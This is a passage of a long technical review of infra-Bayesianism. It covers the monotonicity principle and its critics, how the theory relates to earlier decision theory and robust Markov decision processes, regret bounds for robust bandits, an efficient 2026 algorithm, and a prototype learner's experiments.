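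Under this restriction, which Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle, running more programs can make things better by the agent's standards but never worse. An agent that cares only about itself must therefore regard death as the worst possible outcome and extra copies of itself as harmless. Most people disagree, and can imagine lives so bad that it would be better if nobody lived them. In Matolcsi's example, an agent can get an ice cream by creating a hell in which people suffer for eons. The agent does so because it values the ice cream and gives the suffering no weight.

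Kosoy told Filan that the principle was the weirdest and most controversial thing about the framework. About a year after the original post, Kosoy described the principle's apparent conflict with human preferences as the strongest objection. Kosoy's thinking had changed a little by then, but every solution still involved accepting something philosophically strange. Kosoy had spent most of that year on bandit problems and hadn't made much progress on physicalism's open problems, but physicalism remained Kosoy's best guess about how an agent should reason about a universe that contains the agent.

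Kosoy and Appel had listed four possible ways out, roughly in order of plausibility. The most plausible was that perfect physicalists must obey the principle, but humans aren't perfect physicalists. Humans evolved to think from their own point of view, so we may need a theory of agents who do that within a physicalist universe. Another was that the mathematics is wrong somewhere. One could also discard the possibilities in which extra programs are running, but then detailed and rough descriptions of the same universe would no longer fit together, which Kosoy and Appel expected to damage learning.

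The originators thought uncertainty about death was a less likely answer. An agent that has never died can't be sure that death is the end, and it might rank death above the worst outcome because it hopes for an afterlife. The originators considered accepting the principle and its consequences the least plausible option, but they wanted to keep studying agents that obey it because they might discover a better version of the theory.

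In discussions with Matolcsi, Kosoy suggested a practical defence. If the universe available to the agent is finite, any region it uses for a hell is one it can't use for something good. Matolcsi replied that the agent would still enslave everyone on Earth if that let it colonise the rest of space a little faster, and that it might even create torture chambers for the new and valuable experience of rescuing someone from one. Kosoy made clear that these arguments needed investigation and that nobody should build a powerful AI based on them.

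Matolcsi considered physicalism a failed framework. This mattered for the theory's practical prospects because Kosoy's proposed method for aligning a powerful AI depended on physicalism. Kosoy thought the method was the most promising direction available, but Matolcsi hardly looked into it, mainly because of the monotonicity principle.

In April 2023 Matolcsi argued that the difficulty went beyond physicalism. An infra-Bayesian agent assumes the worst about everything it hasn't observed, so it will assume that countless copies of a person are already being tortured somewhere, perhaps inside quarks. If torturing a second identical copy adds much less harm than torturing the first, the agent will conclude that torturing one more makes almost no difference. Kosoy replied that this follows only if the agent's hypotheses allow that anything at all might be running somewhere. Physicalism allows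 this because it makes rough and detailed descriptions consistent, which Kosoy suspected was important for learning but hadn't proved to be necessary.

Kosoy's reply seems right, though limited. The hypotheses in a robust bandit problem are about the results of the agent's own choices, so hidden copies never come up. Someone could reject physicalism completely and still find the rest of the theory useful.

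### What other researchers already had

Researchers elsewhere had been using sets of probability distributions and worst-case reasoning for decades, so they also had to ask what infra-Bayesianism would add to their tools.

Kosoy acknowledged to Filan that the update rule was equivalent to one the economic theorists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler had published in 1993. Under their rule, an agent that has made an observation compares two plans by asking which was better from the start, holding fixed the payoffs in the cases the observation ruled out. In the urn example, this gives the same answers as the scales and offsets do.

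Kosoy did claim some credit for the form of the rule. Gilboa and Schmeidler described it as an ordering of policies, while Kosoy and Appel described it as an operation on sets of a-measures and on functions that give worst-case values. Their form lets one write down what the agent believes at each step and continue from there, which is useful for a theory of learning. But a decision theorist who only wanted to know what a consistent agent should choose already had the answer.

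Kosoy thought it was new to combine these ideas with reinforcement learning and to apply the result to Newcomb's problem. A reader of Matolcsi's review questioned how much the theory contributed to that problem. The Nirvana trick assigns infinite reward to the cases one wants the agent to ignore, and the reader asked why one shouldn't just exclude them. On this view, someone has already chosen the answer by deciding which cases the agent should ignore.

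Kosoy answered that newer versions don't need the trick, and that the reader had missed a more important point about learning. Causal and evidential decision theory both assume that the agent already knows how the world works. Ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't assume this, and its agents can handle Newcomb's original problem, but they can fail to get the best reward in repeated games of the same kind. Infra-Bayesian agents provably succeed as long as the game is pseudocausal. Kosoy at first doubted that any learner could also handle the remaining cases, such as Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. An agent should drop a hypothesis when it sees something the hypothesis rules out, but these cases seemed to require it to keep acting as if the hypothesis were true. Kosoy then corrected this, saying that a physicalist agent would take one box in a simple repeated version of the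 transparent problem, though it might still take both in more complicated ones.

The reader liked the point about learning but expected more of a learning agent. They decided that a thorough study of infra-Bayesianism wasn't worthwhile, citing the depth of the philosophical disagreement rather than the mathematics.

Engineers and operations researchers had robust Markov decision processes, which Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, developed in papers published in 2005. In these models, each state and action has a set of possible probabilities for the next state, and the planner looks for the policy with the best worst case. If the probabilities for each state and action can vary independently of the others, the planner can find this policy by working backwards from the final step, much as in an ordinary Markov decision process. In the basic model, the planner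 knows the sets from the start and doesn't have to learn which are correct. Someone who runs a warehouse and has a rough idea of the demand often needs nothing more, and infra-Bayesianism would then add nothing.

Others had brought learning into such models. In 2013 Shiau Hong Lim, Huan Xu and Shie Mannor studied a world that is partly random and partly controlled by an adversary, where the learner doesn't know which part is which. They gave an algorithm whose regret is similar to that in a purely random world. This is in the spirit of infra-Bayesianism, although the learner faces only one kind of uncertainty, in a small world whose state it can see.

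The closest match is a 2020 paper by Yi Tian and colleagues on games against an opponent whose moves the learner can't see. Competing with the best reply to what the opponent actually did is too hard, so they measured regret against a weaker benchmark, the result that the best strategy would guarantee against any opponent. They proved that total regret over K games grows roughly as K to the power of two thirds, so the average regret per game shrinks toward zero.

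This becomes infra-Bayesianism with only a change of vocabulary. Each move the unseen opponent might make gives a distribution over what happens next, and these distributions together with their averages form a credal set. The opponent is Murphy, and the benchmark is the one Kosoy and Appel use. Kosoy told Filan that work on zero-sum games was equivalent to a certain infra-Bayesian problem, and later cited Tian and colleagues as evidence that good algorithms exist. Their work is good evidence of that, but it also shows that researchers could prove an infra-Bayesian result without learning the theory.

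Tian and colleagues lacked a general theory of beliefs. Their learner plays a game with a limited number of states, which it can observe, and starts afresh after each game. It cannot use a rule such as "every second bit is 0" in a world too big to describe, or handle a predictor that reacts to its policy.

Statisticians later arrived at credal sets from a different starting point. In *Credal Learning Theory* (2024), Michele Caprio and colleagues consider a learner with several sets of training data from related but different sources. The learner uses these to build a credal set for the data it may encounter next, and the paper gives bounds on its errors, including when no available model is exactly right. But this learner only makes predictions and takes no actions, so it doesn't need to explore and has no plans that could become inconsistent partway through.

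None of these approaches covers everything that infra-Bayesianism does, so a researcher who wanted partial hypotheses, sequential decisions, learning and predictors in a single theory had a reason to switch. But few people needed all of these at once. Someone with a narrower problem would have had to learn a lot of new vocabulary and then, in most cases, prove the useful theorem themselves. Kosoy's paper on robust bandits, for example, didn't appear until 2024.

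## The view that the theory needed specialists and time

In 2020, infra-Bayesianism had plenty of definitions for learning theorists to study but hardly any bounds on regret. The group took another four years to produce its first substantial one. Such work may simply take that long, and new foundations in mathematics often attract few people besides their inventors at first. If that is the case here, a small following after six years is weak evidence against either the writing or the theory.

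In the 2022 interview, Kosoy described working by solving the simplest nontrivial model and then relaxing its assumptions. A forum commenter compared the theory to Judea Pearl's causal graphs, diagrams with arrows from causes to effects, which also spread slowly. The comparison is encouraging, but Pearl's graphs eventually caught on, and slow starters that never did are easy to forget. A young theory has few specialists whether it is good or bad, so a better test is whether those specialists prove things that other people can check.

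The 2020 posts instead began with the most general beliefs. The papers of 2024 to 2026 follow Kosoy's method much more closely and start with one simple kind of repeated choice.

### The robust bandit game

Learning theorists call the options in a bandit problem arms, so the bird's three levers are arms. In a robust bandit, even the true hypothesis doesn't specify a single distribution of outcomes for each arm. It gives each arm a credal set, which is a set of probability distributions.

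Kosoy and Pathak define the game as follows. The learner knows the arms, the possible outcomes, the reward for each combination of arm and outcome, the list of hypotheses and the number of rounds, T. Before play starts, an adversary picks one hypothesis, h\*, and keeps it hidden. Every round then has four steps:

1. The learner picks an arm x.
2. The adversary picks any distribution in the credal set that h\* assigns to x.
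3. Chance draws an outcome y from that distribution, and the learner sees it.
4. The learner receives the reward r(x, y).

The adversary can pick a different distribution each time and can react to everything that has happened so far. An arm's value, v\*(x), is its expected reward under the worst distribution in its set. V\* is the value of the best arm, and regret is

R_T = T·V\* − E[total reward].

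The learner is therefore competing with someone who knows the true hypothesis but doesn't know what the adversary will do.

Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* gives an example with traffic lights. One road leads from a residential area to the beach, another from the same area to the cinema, and a third crosses both. Each day the learner sets the lights at the two crossings and sees how many people drive on each road. Its reward is minus the total time drivers spend waiting. The expected number of trips on the third road and the expected total of leisure trips are both fixed but unknown. How the leisure trips divide between the beach and the cinema depends on the weather, the films and perhaps the lights themselves, so the hypotheses let the adversary choose the split.

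Suppose that both fixed numbers are 1,000 trips a day and that every light has a 60-second cycle. A driver who faces r seconds of red has an r/60 chance of having to stop, and then waits r/2 seconds on average. The expected wait is therefore r²/120 seconds. If leisure drivers face 40 seconds of red at both crossings, they wait an average of 13.3 seconds each. Drivers on the third road then face 20 seconds of red at each crossing and wait an average of 6.7 seconds over the two. The total is 20,000 seconds however the leisure drivers split between the crossings. No other setting guarantees a lower total, because the adversary can send all the leisure drivers to the crossing where their red light is longer. V\* is therefore −20,000.

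Someone who knew that everybody was going to the beach could reduce the total to below 16,000 seconds by setting equal red times at the beach crossing and only ten seconds of red for the third road at the other crossing. Regret is not measured against this total, because no learner could be sure of matching it.

The two classical kinds of bandit don't fit this problem. In a stochastic bandit, each arm has a fixed distribution of rewards, but here drivers change their habits. The theory of adversarial bandits allows for that, but it requires either a limited number of arms or rewards that vary in a regular way from one arm to the next. A city has infinitely many ways to time its lights, and a small change might make many drivers switch roads.

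### The first bound and its geometry

Kosoy proved that regret grows roughly as √T, where T is the number of rounds, for a family of problems that includes the traffic example. Over a hundred times as many rounds, the total regret is about ten times larger, so the average regret per round is about ten times smaller.

The learner keeps a set of hypotheses that fit the evidence so far. It picks the most optimistic one and plays the arm it recommends until the average outcome is precise enough to rule out a large part of the set. Then it discards the hypotheses that fit badly and repeats the process. It needs only a limited number of rounds before the remaining hypotheses agree closely enough.

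The bound depends on the number of dimensions needed to describe the hypotheses, as in classical theory. It also depends on two geometric quantities that have no classical counterpart, according to *Linear infra-Bayesian Bandits* (Kosoy, 2024).

One of them is a generalised sine, S, which measures how sharply a hypothesis cuts through the space of possible outcomes. In a simple example, the average outcome is a point in a disc of radius 1, the reward is how far the point lies to the right of the centre, and the true hypothesis confines the point to a horizontal line. If the line goes through the centre, the adversary can choose its left end, for a reward of −1, and moving the line up by 0.01 hardly changes this. But if the line is at a height of 0.99, its left end gives a reward of −0.14, and moving it up by 0.01 leaves only the top of the disc, where the reward is 0. A small error in the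 line's height therefore causes a much larger error in the worst-case reward. S is 1 for the line through the centre, 0.14 for the line at 0.99 and 0 for a line that only touches the disc. The bound on regret grows in proportion to 1/S.

The other quantity, R, generalises the condition number of a matrix. Roughly, it is large when some differences between hypotheses affect the constraints on outcomes much less than others do. In the thesis behind the journal paper, Kosoy gave examples where any bound of this general type must depend on S, and others where it must depend on R. Both quantities therefore reflect real difficulties in learning rather than by-products of the proof.

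The theorem also requires credal sets defined by equations. The urn with thirty red balls out of ninety meets this requirement, with S equal to 1, because its credal set contains every distribution that gives red a probability of exactly one third. A coin whose probability of heads lies between 0.3 and 0.45 doesn't meet it, because its credal set is defined by inequalities. Kosoy found in early attempts that simple problems defined by inequalities often had poor regret bounds. This is a significant restriction, since an interval of probabilities is probably the first credal set most people would think of.

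Another of Kosoy's examples gives an idea of how large the bound can be. A doctor chooses doses of several medicines each month for a patient with three possible symptoms. Two of the symptoms respond to treatment in ways that studies have described, apart from five unknown numbers that depend on the patient. The third symptom is unpredictable, so the adversary controls it. Kosoy calculates that S is 1 and R is at most 12, with ten dimensions for the hypotheses and five for the constraints. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bound is

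R · 10² · 5^(5/6) · √T / S,

or about 4,600√T. If the best and worst possible months differ by 1 in reward, regret can't exceed T anyway. The bound therefore guarantees nothing until T reaches about 21 million months, or nearly two million years.

Such bounds have to hold for the worst problem in a large family, and learners usually do much better, so this one doesn't predict how long the doctor would take to learn. Theorists also care more about the √T than about the number in front of it. But the example shows that the result was far from anything a practitioner could rely on. Kosoy later described the work as a toy-model test of whether infra-Bayesian learning needs an impossible amount of data. In the toy model it didn't, which hadn't been obvious in 2020.

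### A wider class of decisions

The 2025 paper by Appel and Kosoy covers far more than bandits. Each round, the learner takes an action and receives an observation, but an action can be a complete strategy for a game with many moves, and the observation can be everything that happens in that game. The setting therefore includes a large part of reinforcement learning. One example is a robot that cooks and cleans. Fixed probabilities describe its movements and the objects it handles fairly well, but describing the people around it requires a set of distributions, especially if they react to what the robot did before.

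The paper extends a theory by Dylan Foster and colleagues about how hard it is to learn to make good decisions. A good learner should choose actions that earn a high reward or, failing that, teach it something. Foster and colleagues measured the difficulty of a problem with a decision-estimation coefficient, which is the largest regret the learner might have under any model that it couldn't easily distinguish from its current beliefs by taking its chosen actions.

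With credal sets, "couldn't tell apart" is no longer symmetric. A coin with a 0.4 chance of heads is consistent with the hypothesis that the chance is somewhere between 0.3 and 0.45. But an adversary bound only by that hypothesis could produce long stretches with a 0.3 chance of heads, which the coin would be unlikely to produce. Appel and Kosoy therefore define the distance from one set to another as the distance to the second set from the member of the first that is farthest from it. In the example, the distance is zero from the coin to the interval but positive from the interval to the coin.

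Their upper and lower bounds are further apart than the classical ones, but still close enough to determine which classes of models are learnable in a useful sense, meaning that regret grows as T raised to some power below 1. Their learner predicts outcomes using a version of the betting market from Kosoy's 2017 work.

Appel and Kosoy also improved two earlier results. For linear robust bandits, they replaced the square of the hypothesis dimension in the bound with the dimension itself. If the rest of the formula stays the same, the doctor's bound becomes informative after about 18,000 years. For games against an unseen opponent, they reduced the growth of regret to √T, from T^(2/3) in earlier work on zero-sum games. Again leaving out constants and logarithms, the improvement starts at about 40 games if there are ten states, four actions and ten moves per game, and at about 400 million games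 if there are a hundred states.

The learner also benefits when the world is more favourable than the worst case. Several models can be true at once, some vaguer than others. A learner with low regret under all of them eventually earns at least about as much as the most favourable true model guarantees. But neither this paper nor the 2024 one shows how to compute the learner's choices in a reasonable time.

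### A learner that a computer could run

Looking back on the 2024 work after its journal publication, Kosoy wrote that there was still no efficient algorithm for linear robust bandits, probably because nobody had got around to finding one rather than because it was very difficult. If so, the theory needed more people to work on it more than it needed new ideas.

Kosoy and Pathak took up the problem in 2026. They wanted a learner whose computing time grows no faster than a fixed power of T and of the size of the problem's description. They also required its regret to grow as a power of T with an exponent below 1. Without that requirement, a learner could put off its long calculations until so many rounds had passed that the time taken fell within the limit.

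In their version, arms and outcomes are points in two balls, and the reward is a linear function of both. Each hypothesis is a set of linear equations, Cy + Bx + d = 0, connecting the arm x with the average outcome y. The adversary can produce any average outcome that satisfies the true equations. When the number 1, the arm and the average outcome are combined into one vector, the equations confine it to a linear subspace. The learner must learn enough about this subspace to choose good arms.

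If outcomes had no noise, the learner could build up the subspace one direction at a time, adding a direction whenever it saw something new. Because they do have noise, it keeps an ellipsoid of vectors that it currently regards as possible. The simpler of Kosoy and Pathak's two algorithms divides the game into blocks of n rounds and does the following in each block:

1. For every arm, find the average outcomes whose vectors lie inside the ellipsoid.
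2. If some arm has none, choose that arm. Otherwise choose the arm with the best worst-case reward over the outcomes found.
3. Play the chosen arm n times and average the outcomes. Averaging reduces the noise to about 1/√n.
4. If the average falls outside the ellipsoid, enlarge the ellipsoid to include it. If it falls inside, change nothing.

At first the ellipsoid is so small that no arm has any possible outcomes. Even as the ellipsoid grows, the learner tends to underestimate what the adversary can do, so it is optimistic about its arms. If the adversary does something unexpected, the learner adds it to the ellipsoid. Otherwise, the learner earns about as much as it expected. The learner may never discover some of the adversary's options, but an option that the adversary never uses doesn't reduce the learner's reward.

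To bound the regret, Kosoy and Pathak separate the blocks that change the ellipsoid from those that don't. A block that changes it can cost as much as n times the range of the reward. But every change increases the ellipsoid's volume by more than 40%, and the volume has a limit, so the number of these blocks grows only with the logarithm of n. In a block that changes nothing, the average reward is at most about 1/√n below V\*. Over n rounds this costs about √n, and with about T/n such blocks the cost is T/√n. Leaving out constants and logarithms, the total regret is at most about

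n + T/√n.

Short blocks leave too much noise, and long ones waste too many rounds on a bad arm, as the figures for a million rounds show.

| Block length n | Blocks that change the ellipsoid | Other blocks | Total regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 100,000 | 100,100 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 250,000 | 250,000 | 2,000 | 252,000 |

The two losses are equal when n = T/√n, which gives n = T^(2/3). Each loss is then T^(2/3), so the regret is also T^(2/3), ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

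The better algorithm checks the average after every round instead of at the end of a block, and moves on as soon as the outcomes are far enough outside the ellipsoid. When it scores an arm, it considers every outcome but adds a bonus to the rewards of those outside the ellipsoid, so far-fetched outcomes rarely determine the worst case. The size of the bonus depends on a number λ that the learner chooses in advance. A block of n rounds then adds about λ + n/λ to the regret. The number of blocks grows only with the logarithm of T, so the total is about λ + T/λ, and choosing λ = √T gives a regret of about √T. For a million rounds, that is roughly 1,000, compared with 10,000 for the simpler algorithm.

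No learner can improve on this growth rate by more than logarithmic factors. Linear robust bandits include ordinary stochastic linear bandits as a special case, and other researchers had proved a √T lower bound for those in 2008.

The main computational difficulty is choosing the arm, because the learner must find the one with the largest minimum value. Kosoy and Pathak use convex duality to turn the inner minimum into a maximum, so that only a single maximisation problem remains. This problem isn't convex, so a simple search could stop at a local peak. But it needs only nine quadratic constraints, however many dimensions the arms and outcomes have. Daniel Bienstock proved in 2016 that a computer can solve such problems to high accuracy in polynomial time.

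Small changes to the setting make the problem NP-hard, which means that an efficient algorithm for it would give efficient algorithms for many problems that computer scientists think have none. This happens if the outcomes form a simplex (the higher-dimensional version of a triangle), if the arms form a general polytope (a shape with flat faces), or if the equations may depend on the arm, the outcome and the hypothesis in a slightly more complicated way. In all of these cases, finding the best arm is hard even for someone who already knows the true hypothesis. Kosoy and Pathak also give an example in which finding the best arm is easy but learning is hard.

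A simplex is the natural shape for outcomes that come from a finite list, such as the eight combinations of the patient's three symptoms, so the efficient learner doesn't cover the doctor's problem or the traffic lights. NP-hardness concerns how the work grows as problems get larger, so a computer might still cope with eight combinations. Kosoy's guess was right about a special case, which took two people a few months, but looks too optimistic about linear robust bandits in general.

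### How much of the 2020 theory the papers use

The papers contain almost none of the machinery that readers had struggled with. Even the vocabulary changed.

| | 2020 posts | 2024 paper | 2025 paper | 2026 paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the approach | Infra-Bayesian | Imprecise | Robust | Robust |
| A belief | Infradistribution | Credal set | Imprecise belief, meaning a credal set | Credal set |
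| Whoever picks the worst case | Murphy | The adversary, or nature | Nature | The adversary |
| What evidence changes | The a-measures | The set of surviving hypotheses | An estimated model | An ellipsoid |

Kosoy dropped "infra-Bayesian" from the thesis title because the guarantee holds for every hypothesis on the list. The learner has no prior over hypotheses, so it isn't Bayesian in any interesting sense. "Robust" aligned the name with robust Markov decision processes, which Appel and Kosoy describe as the basis for their approach. By 2026, Kosoy and Pathak did not use the word "infra-Bayesian" in their main text, and they included none of the 2020 posts among their 81 references.

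The papers also drop the offsets and the special update rule, which kept the 2020 agent to its original plan. In the papers, an algorithm is a complete plan from the start, and the theorems are about how well that plan does over all T rounds. The learner revises its estimates as it goes, but they don't have to form a full infra-Bayesian belief.

The specialists did produce theorems, but a learning theorist could have started on the same problems in 2020 with credal sets and a worst-case benchmark, without knowing about a-measures. This weakens the view that the theory mainly needed time. The years spent developing the general theory may have helped Kosoy and Appel see which problems were worth solving, but it is hard to show that the theorems depended on that theory.

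The general theory could still turn out to be necessary. Kosoy called extending the 2024 results to infradistributions that aren't credal sets a natural open question, but left it out of the thesis because explaining why it matters would have taken too much background. The best argument for the 2020 posts would be a theorem that needs these more general infradistributions and matters to people outside the group, but these papers don't contain one.

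### Reviewers, other theorists and AI

Specialists outside the group have at least checked some of this work. Kosoy submitted the bandit paper to the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in November 2024, which published it in July 2025. The Conference on Learning Theory accepted Appel and Kosoy's paper in 2025 and Kosoy's *Ambiguous Online Learning* in 2026. Forum readers also found mistakes. One spotted a false claim in a footnote to *Linear infra-Bayesian Bandits*. The claim was about a different kind of belief that might make one of the geometric parameters unnecessary, and Kosoy withdrew it.

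The papers are also easier to approach. Kosoy thanked Shai Shalev-Shwartz, the thesis adviser, for emphasising the need for examples, and the traffic lights appear on the second page of the journal version. Appel and Kosoy's paper runs to 83 pages in the conference proceedings, but a commenter on the 2025 forum announcement, *New Paper: Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory*, pointed out that the first 13 pages explain all the results and the rest is proofs. A reader who didn't care about the examples could stop at page 11.

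A paper can pass review without other theorists building on it or even noticing it. Pour, Mansouri and Ben-David (2026), in *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers*, studied a closely related problem, motivated by language models, where many but not all answers to a prompt are acceptable. Each of their hypotheses assigns a set of correct labels to every question, and the learner has to give one label from the true set.

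The results depend heavily on the feedback the learner receives. In one example there are three labels and three hypotheses, each of which rules out a different label. If the learner sees the full set of correct labels after every round, its total regret never exceeds about 1.6. If it sees only one correct label and never finds out whether its own answer was right, an adversary can make its regret grow by at least one ninth per round indefinitely. If it sees one correct label and also finds out whether it made a mistake, its regret grows at worst roughly as the square root of the number of rounds.

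Kosoy and Pathak describe this framework as close in spirit to robust bandits, since a hypothesis again gives only a partial description. The important difference is that in a robust bandit, the adversary's choice also affects the reward. In the work by Pour and colleagues, every label in the set is equally good, so the choice of which one to reveal affects only what the learner finds out. Still, Pour and colleagues don't mention Kosoy's approach in their section on related work, which discusses several earlier approaches to learning with sets of answers. This is only one paper, and other theorists may well cite the group. But these three work on online learning, the area where one would most expect the group's papers to be known, and they reached a similar idea from a different direction.

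Some of the need for specialists may be disappearing. GPT-6 Astra, working from Kosoy and Pathak's notes, improved their T^(2/3) bound to √T. In 2024, that step would probably have required another mathematician, or several more months of work from the existing ones. But Kosoy and Pathak had already chosen the problem and found a working algorithm for the model to improve.

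## What people outside the group have done with it

People outside the group have built one working infra-Bayesian program, borrowed the theory's main idea for a large plan to make AI safe, and occasionally mentioned the theory elsewhere. No deployed system is known to use it.

It helps to sort this work by how much of the theory people needed, since a paper that only mentions infra-Bayesianism in a list doesn't rely on it.

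| Level | What it takes | What outsiders have done |
|---|---|---|
| Mention | Naming or citing the theory | A wiki entry and a few citations in academic papers |
| Borrowed concept | Taking an idea from it without its theorems | A plan for safe AI and some forum arguments |
| Theoretical extension | New definitions or results | A few forum posts, mostly by people with ties to Kosoy |
| Implementation | A program that stores and updates infra-Bayesian beliefs | One research prototype |
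| Practical application | Using it on a real problem | Nothing |

A search for "infra-Bayesianism" on the preprint server arXiv finds only the prototype, by Aryal and colleagues. Other papers cite the theory but don't appear in that search, so the table also draws on LessWrong posts filed under the subject and on the references in some related work on safe AI, imprecise probability and universal agents. This method could easily miss a paper that cites only the robust bandit results, and it would not find a company using the theory privately.

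### How the prototype stores its beliefs

The program by Aryal and colleagues is the clearest case of external use. They wrote it in SPAR, which pairs people new to AI safety research with a mentor, in this case Paul Rapoport of the University of Chicago. Fourteen participants share first authorship, with affiliations including Fresno State and the University of Zurich. SPAR and an organisation called Kairos provided all the funding, and nobody on the team lists an affiliation with CORAL. The paper relies on the originators' posts, but nothing in it suggests that Kosoy or Appel took part.

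The team calls the program the first proof-of-concept implementation of an infra-Bayesian learner, which seems to be right. Such a learner is hard to implement because an infradistribution is usually an infinite set, and a computer can't check every member to find the worst case.

The program doesn't have to keep every a-measure in the set. Averages of other members never change the worst case, so it can discard them and keep only the corners of the set, much as one can describe a triangle by its three corners. It can also discard any a-measure that never gives a lower value than some other member.

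In the urn example, this leaves two a-measures, one for the urn with no black balls and one for the urn with sixty. The a-measure for the urn with thirty is halfway between them. After the agent hears "not yellow", these two corners alone give the same worst cases as the full set, 2/3 for "black" and 1/3 for "red".

The urn with thirty black balls is still halfway between the other two after the update. This holds in general because the update is linear before the final rescaling, so averaging two a-measures and then updating gives the same result as updating them and then averaging. The update therefore creates no new corners, and the program only has to update the existing ones.

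The program can build beliefs in several ways. A single a-measure represents a hypothesis with no Knightian uncertainty. A classical mixture averages several beliefs using weights, like a Bayesian prior. A Knightian mixture puts several beliefs into one set without weights and leaves the choice to Murphy. Mixtures can contain other mixtures, but the number of corners can then grow quickly. A classical mixture of ten beliefs with two corners each can have up to 1,024.

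The program also needs a compact way to store probabilities over whole histories. For a bandit arm that pays either 1 or 0, the order of the results doesn't matter, so it only has to remember the number of pulls, N, and the number of rewards, R. If an a-measure gives weight c_i to the possibility that the arm pays with probability p_i, then the probability of a particular history is

Σ c_i · p_i^R · (1 − p_i)^(N−R).

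In each round, the agent calculates the worst-case value of every policy on a finite list and picks the policy with the highest one. A policy can be random, such as taking one box 70% of the time. The agent draws an action from the policy and gives both the action and the policy to the environment, so that a predictor can respond to the policy itself. The agent then updates its beliefs on what it observes.

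### Checking the program and playing Newcomb's game

The team first checked that the program gives ordinary Bayesian behaviour when it should. They gave an infra-Bayesian agent a single a-measure containing the same hypotheses as a Bayesian agent, and ran both on four two-armed bandit problems. With matched random numbers, the two agents behaved identically.

Next they tried an environment with real Knightian uncertainty. Each of two arms gives a reward of 1 or 0, and the probability of getting 1 can change arbitrarily every round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent compares the lower limits and always pulls the second arm, which guarantees it an average of 0.4 a round.

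Each Bayesian agent in this comparison starts out certain of one extreme case. An agent that is certain the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4 pulls the first arm. If they are really 0.3 and 0.8, it loses 0.5 a round compared with an agent that knew the true probabilities. The infra-Bayesian agent loses at most 0.3 a round, when the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.4.

This comparison is a weak test. A Bayesian who considers every allowed pair of probabilities equally likely expects 0.5 from the first arm and 0.6 from the second, and so makes the same choice as the infra-Bayesian agent. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge this. They argue that the limits alone don't determine which prior a Bayesian should use. That is true, but the uniform prior is the first one most people would try.

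The infra-Bayesian agent doesn't learn anything in this experiment, and isn't meant to. It would stay with the second arm even if the first kept giving higher rewards, because an adversary could be making the first arm look attractive to exploit the agent later.

The team also tested Newcomb's problem with a predictor that is sometimes wrong. The payoffs are again 1 for the transparent box and 10 for a full opaque one. If the predictor is right with probability α, an agent that always takes only the opaque box earns an average of 10α, and one that always takes both earns 11 − 10α. Taking only the opaque box is therefore better when α is above 0.55, and taking both is better when α is below it. With a 90% accurate predictor, the averages are 9 for the opaque box alone and 2 for both.

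The program consistently chose the better policy. Aryal and colleagues report that the approach also works in a coordination game and in Death in Damascus, a puzzle in which Death waits in whichever city he predicts you will go to. Some versions of these games require the agent to choose at random.

The agent knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so it had nothing to learn. Anyone who worked out the average payoff of each policy would have made the same choices. The result shows that the program can handle a world that responds to its policy, which many reinforcement learners can't do reliably. It doesn't show that an agent could discover such a predictor for itself.

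### The trap bandit

The last experiment is the most interesting, because the agent both has Knightian uncertainty and learns. One of two arms gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.7, and the other gives the same reward with probability 0.3. In a safe world, these are the only rewards. In a risky world, the agent also occasionally loses 1,000 when it pulls the 0.7 arm.

Neither kind of agent knows at first which arm is better or whether the world is risky. The Bayesian agent has probabilities for both, while the infra-Bayesian agent has ordinary probabilities for which arm is better but Knightian uncertainty about the risk. The "greedy" Bayesian agents in the table always choose the arm with the highest expected reward.

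| Risky worlds | Agent | Runs with a catastrophe | Median regret | 95th percentile of regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian who expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 | 144 |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian who expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 | 960 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 | 40 |
| 1% | Greedy Bayesian who expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 | 4.8 |

The team also tried Bayesian agents that use Thompson sampling, which means drawing a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and acting as if it were true. In the mostly risky worlds, these agents had a catastrophe in 7.5% of runs with the right prior and 64.5% with the wrong one, so exploring differently didn't make up for the wrong prior.

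The regret figures are consistent with runs of 100 rounds in which the trap goes off on 1% of pulls. In a risky world, the trapped arm then yields 0.7 − 10, or −9.3, per pull on average, and the other arm yields 0.3, so each pull of the trapped arm adds 9.6 to the regret. The infra-Bayesian agent typically pulled it once, while the Bayesian agent with the wrong prior typically pulled it about 64 times.

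In a safe world, each choice of the worse arm adds only 0.4 to the agent's regret, so a median regret of 39.6 means that the infra-Bayesian agent chose the worse arm in 99 rounds out of 100. It had learned which arm gave the higher reward, but avoided that arm because the trap would be there. It earned about 30 over the run, when it could have earned 70.

Whether this is sensible depends on how common risky worlds are. If one treats the medians as averages, the infra-Bayesian agent does better than the Bayesian who expects 1% of worlds to be risky once the true share exceeds about 6%. A Bayesian with the right prior did as well as the infra-Bayesian agent when most worlds were risky and far better when most were safe. The argument for the infra-Bayesian agent is that people often don't know the right prior, but guarding against risky worlds can mean doing much worse when most worlds are safe.

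The experiment also doesn't test the problem that infra-Bayesianism was designed to solve, because every agent's hypotheses include the true one. Even the badly informed Bayesian gives risky worlds a prior probability of 1%, and after one catastrophe it becomes certain that it is in one. A better test would put the agents in a world that none of their complete hypotheses describes, but where a partial hypothesis is still true and useful.

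The team compared its agent only with Bayesian agents. A planner from the older literature on robust decision processes, or an agent with plain credal sets and a plan fixed at the start, might have been just as cautious about the trap. The experiments therefore don't show how much the offsets and the special update rule contributed.

The program also handles only problems with finitely many outcomes, short lists of hypotheses, and no states, so an action never changes the situation the agent faces next. The team was already working on problems with several steps. It has published its code, and a workshop at the 2026 Reinforcement Learning Conference accepted the paper.

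Aryal and colleagues also acknowledge that regret remains linear, meaning the agent keeps falling further behind their benchmark at a steady rate however long it plays. This is partly because the benchmark is someone who knows the true world. Kosoy and Appel instead compare the agent with the best average reward that can be guaranteed. When the arms' probabilities keep changing, that guarantee is 0.4 a round. The agent always earns at least this much on average, so it has no regret by the theory's own measure.

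### David Dalrymple's plans for safe AI

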